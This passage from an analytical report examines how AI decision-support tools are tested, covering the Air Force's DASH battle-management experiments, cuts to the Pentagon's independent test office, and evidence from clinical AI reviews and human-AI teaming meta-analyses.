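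The first experiment had the clearest published design. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force account, reports that the battle managers first worked through a scenario without the new tools, then used the tools in similar but not identical scenarios. Because everyone worked unaided first, some of the improvement could have come from practice. Having half the crews start with the tools would have allowed the testers to separate the effect of practice from that of the tools.

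In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), from the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense). That is about 300 options per problem from each tool. Checking all of one tool's solutions in the same hour would leave about 0.6 seconds for each. One tool's recommendations were 70% valid, so about 90 of every 300 options would be flawed. The Air Force thought a single adjustment would have raised the valid share above 90%.

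Major General Robert Claude gave a less favourable account of the same experiment in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said that AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, which makes the AI about 400 times as fast per plan. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. If a planner needed one minute to check each AI plan, and the human plans needed no checking, the AI would be only about five times as fast.

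With so many options, software will probably have to filter which ones people see. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* describes what the Air Force calls "human-on-the-loop", in which the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and a person makes the final decisions. A test of this arrangement has to include the ranking, because planners cannot choose a good plan if the software ranks it too low for them to see.

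### How much the 97% figure shows

Six companies and a military team supplied tools for DASH 3. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people made for the same kinds of problem. These problems included protecting a drifting Navy ship and investigating an unusual electromagnetic signal.

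The comparison is between the best of seven tools and people in general, and picking the best of seven results overstates skill because the top score is partly luck. For example, if all seven tools really produced valid plans 85% of the time and each submitted 30 plans, the best would score about 93% on average. The public accounts give neither the number of plans nor the other tools' scores, so readers cannot tell how much luck raised the top score, but it could hardly explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%.

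The conditions also made the task hard for the human participants. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gives several reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The problems were deliberately outside participants' normal training, and one junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. Participants had to learn about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and work under time pressure, using unclassified approximations of their normal data. The winning company, meanwhile, had reformatted all the spreadsheets and text so that its tool could read them.

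Some of these conditions are realistic, since planners in a war will face unfamiliar problems under stress. But machine errors were comparable to human errors in the two earlier experiments, so part of the change in DASH 3 may come from people doing worse. Repeating the comparison on a routine strike, with planners who know the aircraft and the data, would help show how large that part is.

The Air Force judged the quality of the plans itself. The published accounts omit who the judges were, what criteria they used and whether they knew which plans came from a machine. Bias is possible in either direction, since a judge might favour the tools the project was set up to develop or penalise an unconventional plan because no officer would have written it. A fairer method would be to put human and machine plans in the same format, mix them, and have two outside experts score each one independently.

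A "valid" plan is one that forces could carry out, but it may still be worse than another valid plan or fail against an enemy who responds well. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund reports that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. Readers cannot use the 3/*n* rule to put an upper bound on the hallucination rate without the number of plans the team checked.

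The biggest gap in the published figures is the performance of human-machine teams, which the experiment was about. The figures cover people alone and the tool alone, and the accounts do not give the share of valid plans that planners approved when they had the tool. One participant described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Planners might have improved such plans or introduced new mistakes, and they might have approved the few bad ones. The mammography experiments suggest that people who see 97 good plans in 100 may become worse at spotting the other three.

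Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Proposing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that forces can execute. If software did each step with 97% reliability, errors were independent and nobody corrected them, only about 67% of plans would be free of errors. A tool can therefore score well on one step even if the whole process produces poor results.

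DefenseScoop reports that the experiments continued in May 2026 with an event that combined several tools and brought in Space Force personnel. Ohlund said that early results again showed much faster decisions but that analysis was still under way. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's account of the 2026 work, describes software that assessed runs in real time, both with and without the companies' tools. The Air Force Research Laboratory concluded that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up operators' attention, but the account gives no workload scores or other figures to support this.

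### Faster fielding and fewer independent testers

The DASH organisers helped to shape the tools, ran the experiments and reported the results, which is normal for experiments meant to improve prototypes. But Congress wants someone more independent to examine the evidence before the US military fields a major weapon, so in 1983 it created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees operational tests and reports the results to Congress.

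Supporters of faster fielding can point to how long weapon programmes take to deliver. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon expected its major weapon programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years in 2019. Programmes often blamed the delays on problems that emerged in testing. A planning tool that took 12 years to arrive would use AI many generations out of date.

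The developmental testing guidebook offers a partial answer by treating testing as a continuum that starts in early design and continues after fielding. This makes sense for software because developers can correct a fault in a planning tool far more easily than one in an aircraft's wing, and because users will encounter situations that no tester thought of.

But skipping a test does not remove the faults it would have revealed, and people will discover them later or not at all. Testing in use works best when errors are obvious and outcomes come quickly. The planning errors in DASH 2 were subtle, and a wrong sensor choice might matter only on a cloudy day. To learn from ordinary use, the military would have to log each recommendation and the planner's response, and have experts regularly review a sample. That requires staff with the time and the right expertise.

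In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E, saying that an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The order limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and a senior leader. This cut well over half of its civilian workforce, which had numbered 82 according to a defence official in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), or 106 filled posts according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

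*Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that two Democratic members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the cuts "dangerous" in October 2025. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, says the office reduced the number of programmes whose operational testing it oversees from 251 to 152.

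The most careful assessment is GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit conducted from January to June that year. It found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but limited the depth and breadth of oversight. The remaining staff had more programmes to cover, including some outside their expertise. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

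The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The drop somewhat overstates the loss of oversight, because some of the programmes had been cancelled or merged. The office's own staff have warned that more weapons could reach troops with unrecorded faults. They have an interest in the office's size, but the warning is still plausible. It is hard to check because, with fewer people looking for faults, the number on record could fall even if the weapons were no better.

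For AI tools, the most important gap in oversight may be in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast-track route for new systems. In February 2026, DOT&E's list included only 15 of about 110 active programmes on that route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff told GAO that the armed services could use the route to avoid some operational tests. The Air Force wants to move tools that do well in DASH onto the classified networks where crews would use them in a war. If a tool went through a fast-track programme not on the list, its operational testing might have no independent overseer.

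GAO counted 45 authorised civilian posts at DOT&E in January 2026, up from 30 in June 2025 but still about half of the 89 before the order. In June 2026 the office was analysing its staffing and workload at Congress's request. GAO suggested that lawmakers consider whether to explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track programmes.

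## What reviews of many tools show about tests and field results

Researchers have tested far more decision-support tools than they have followed into ordinary use. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, searched three databases for studies published between January 2015 and February 2025. They included 23 studies, 20 of which gave enough detail on how the researchers had evaluated the tool. Eight of the 20 tested it live or prospectively, seven used only stored data and four studied users' opinions. Two evaluated a tool after launch, and one tested it in a simulation before launch. (Some studies count in more than one category.)

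In the simulation, researchers in Japan gave 14 doctors written cases and a tool that predicts aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The tool had an AUC of 0.90, but the doctors worried about excessive alerts, biased diagnoses and disruption to their work. Testing on stored data could not have revealed these concerns, so it is surprising that so few teams run similar simulations.

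### How far most evaluations get

The pattern is more extreme for language models. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, used language models to help sort 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,048 used data from real patients. Only 19 of the studies with real data were prospective randomised trials, or 1.8% of that group and 0.4% of the total. At least a quarter of all the studies had a sample smaller than 30. The large number of exam-style studies is a particular concern because, in the Oxford experiment, exam scores were a poor guide to how well people did with the same models.

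For health-care AI more broadly, Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found randomised or other interventional evaluations in 16 of 275 records (5.8%). Of those records, 169 were reviews of other research, so the share among the 106 primary studies was 15%. Neither figure is a rate for the whole field, because Xu and colleagues narrowed down the 43,394 records from their search with automatic rules that favoured prospective or randomised evaluations, reviews, deployments and economic studies. As a result, 62 of the 106 primary studies (58%) had a prospective or randomised evaluation, which is surely far above the true proportion.

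Even in this favourable sample, only 13 records reported a measure of workflow, such as how often staff accepted an alert. The true number may be somewhat higher because the researchers relied mainly on titles and abstracts.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) took every AI-enabled device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 and looked for trials, rather than starting from published studies.

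| Stage | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial measured outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or disability | 3 | 0.2% |

Most makers get clearance by showing that a device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, which does not require a trial of patient outcomes. The count probably misses some trials, because Abulibdeh and colleagues found registrations through links in the FDA's summaries of each device, and a summary written at clearance would not normally mention a trial that began later. Even if they missed nine trials out of ten, three-quarters of the devices would have no trial.

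### The same tool at two stages

Counting evaluations shows how often tools reach the field, but checking how well an earlier test predicted later performance requires results for the same tool at two stages. Saleem and colleagues describe two such pairs of results. A tool that predicts hospital admission from triage notes was right 83% of the time before launch and 74% in use, so its error rate rose by about half. A model that predicts severe Covid-19 had an AUC of 0.87 on stored records from a later period and 0.85 in real time. The table lists these with four pairs from the earlier cases.

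| Tool | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 83% accuracy before launch | 74% in use |
| Severe Covid-19 | AUC 0.87 on stored records | 0.85 in real time |
| Kidney ultrasound in Toronto | AUC 0.90 on stored images | 0.50 in the first silent trial |
| Original Epic sepsis model | AUC 0.76 to 0.83, reported by the developer | 0.63 at Michigan |
| Revised Epic sepsis model | AUC 0.83 to 0.86, reported by the developer | 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, after local retraining |
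| Emergency calls in Copenhagen | 84.1% sensitivity on recordings | 85.0% on live calls |

Accuracy fell a lot for three of the tools and barely changed for the other three, so a buyer can't estimate field accuracy by lowering a developer's figures by a standard amount. The tools that stayed accurate had mostly remained in the same organisation or been retrained for the new one. This is a plausible explanation, but six tools are too few to establish it. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict infections after major abdominal surgery, also found mixed results. PERISCOPE improved when researchers adapted it to local patients, while GloSSI stayed fairly stable at new sites without being adapted.

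Some decline is also normal even when conditions stay the same. If a developer tests several versions and keeps the one that scores highest, that score is partly luck, as it was for the best tool in DASH 3.

A change in a tool's accuracy is also a poor guide to a change in its benefit. Saleem and colleagues cite a tool for deciding which Covid-19 patients to admit. Its performance declined in live use, but its developers reported fewer deaths and transfers to intensive care. Treatment for Covid-19 was improving at the time, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement. In another study, software that detects heart attacks cut the time from arrival to opening the blocked artery from 69 to 61 minutes, but a combined measure of deaths and other serious heart problems over the next year did not improve significantly.

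Even fewer comparisons include the user. In the Oxford experiment and the Copenhagen trial, the tools were less useful with real users than they had looked in earlier tests.

### Better than the person, worse than the tool

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is roughly

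g = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

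These results may seem to conflict, but they answer different questions. The meta-analysis illustrates this with two tasks from one set of experiments:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, people using the AI were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone, which was the better of the two. In the bird task, the combination did better than either alone. Across the experiments, the combination likewise did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's advice.

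The appropriate baseline depends on which options are available. If the law or a hospital's own rules require a doctor to make the decision, the tool can't work alone, and the hospital needs to know whether doctors do better with it than without it. In these experiments, people did better with a tool on average. Comparing the person and tool together with whichever does better alone matters more when someone argues that a person makes a system safer, because the average result suggests that a person often makes a good tool less accurate.

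Even then, average performance is only part of the case for oversight. A doctor who wrongly overrides ten slightly better doses but correctly stops one fatal dose would lower the tool's average score but could still save a life. Most of the experiments measured ordinary accuracy or quality, so they can't show how often this happens.

The same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for, screened and extracted data from experiments with generative AI, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each of these three stages. The update drew 1,955 results from 420 papers.

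| Baseline | 2024 analysis, mostly older kinds of AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Better of person and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The confidence intervals overlap, so the figures do not show that the loss has grown. But an almost entirely different set of studies, with much newer AI, produced the same pattern. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results because few of the experiments measured the AI alone.

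In the 2024 analysis, explaining the AI's output made no significant difference to performance, but in the 2026 analysis, people improved more when the AI gave an explanation. Results were also better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Neither finding shows cause and effect, since experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

Results also varied widely between experiments. In both analyses, more than 90% of the variation came from real differences rather than chance, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular tool on a particular ward. There is less evidence specific to doctors, but it points the same way. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently do better than the model alone. The quality of the clinicians' notes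 improved, but about 26% to 36% still contained factual errors.

### Accountability and oversight after launch

Almost no evidence exists on what happens after an AI error. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports on software that can pursue a goal through several steps, and on related systems. None evaluated who was held accountable for an error or how a patient obtained redress.

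This gap exists partly because the systems are so new. Thirteen of the 28 reports met the review's full definition of an agentic system, and only two of those studied nurses using one in live work, so there were few chances for an error to reach a patient. The review also left out material published outside peer-reviewed journals, such as hospital incident reports, where evidence about accountability might be easier to find.

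*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody has clearly assigned responsibility for monitoring and correcting a clinical tool, or where the people assigned don't do it. Agyei proposes a framework for a tool's whole life, including how to investigate incidents and inform patients. The proposal is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that hospitals using it correct errors faster. A hospital group could test this by following every confirmed AI error for a year and recording how long it took to tell the patient, fix the tool and warn other hospitals that use the tool.

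The blog article *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, none of which reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to continue oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". This conclusion is too strong, because a hospital may have an arrangement that its researchers did not write about. The article also doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal oversight.

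Firmer evidence shows that published monitoring is scarce. El Arab and colleagues' earlier review found 18 studies of clinical AI after development. Those involving live use came mainly from rich countries, and radiology was over-represented. Monitoring was more useful when the hospital had linked it to a way of correcting the tool. An alarm about falling accuracy achieves little if nobody has the authority to retrain the model or switch it off.

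### Which tools reach the field, and which results reach print

Ideally, researchers would measure predictive validity by calculating the correlation between test scores and field results across a large set of tools. None of these reviews contains such a calculation, and selection bias would distort the result even if the data existed.

Tools that fail early tests seldom go to trial. This is sensible, because a trial is expensive and a bad tool could hurt patients, but it leaves researchers comparing tools that all scored well. Suppose that the correlation between test score and field result is *r* across all tools. If only high scorers go to trial, the correlation among those tools is approximately

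r′ = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where *u* is the spread of test scores among the tools that reach a trial, divided by the spread among all tools. If *r* is 0.6, scores follow a bell curve and only the top 10% of tools go to trial, *u* is about 0.41 and *r′* is about 0.29. A researcher who saw only the trials would conclude that tests predict little, even though they had done a useful job of removing bad tools.

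Selection also hides the opposite mistake, which is rejecting a tool that would have helped. A rejected tool might, for example, have found a few patients whom staff usually overlook, but no trial will show this.

Unpublished results distort the record in another way. Imagine 100 trials of tools that had passed their tests, 30 of which show a benefit. If researchers publish 90% of the successes and 40% of the rest, readers will see 27 successes and 28 failures. A good test result will appear to lead to success about half the time, when the true figure is 30%. (The publication rates are invented.)

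The size of this bias for decision-support tools is unclear. Abulibdeh and colleagues found publications for only 12 of the 34 devices with registered trials, and industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. They believe that negative findings are seldom published. But the count doesn't show that the unpublished trials failed, and some may be unfinished. Large trials with disappointing results do get published, including the stethoscope trial, the Copenhagen trial and the trial by Agweyu and colleagues in Kenya, but a hospital can much more easily abandon a small pilot study without reporting the results.

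Publication bias would probably make the benefits look larger in meta-analyses of people working with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of it in 2024. They argue that it could hardly explain why people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, since journals would be more likely to favour gains. It could more easily have inflated the improvement over people working without AI, and the pattern of results in the 2026 data raised the possibility that small studies had exaggerated that improvement.

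Outside tests of products already on sale may have the opposite bias. More journals would want to publish a hospital's finding that a famous tool fails than a finding that it works as advertised. Large falls in accuracy could therefore be over-represented among published pairs, including the six in the table. If research teams publicly registered silent trials and pilot studies before starting them, along with the field results they expected, others could count the abandoned studies and check the forecasts.
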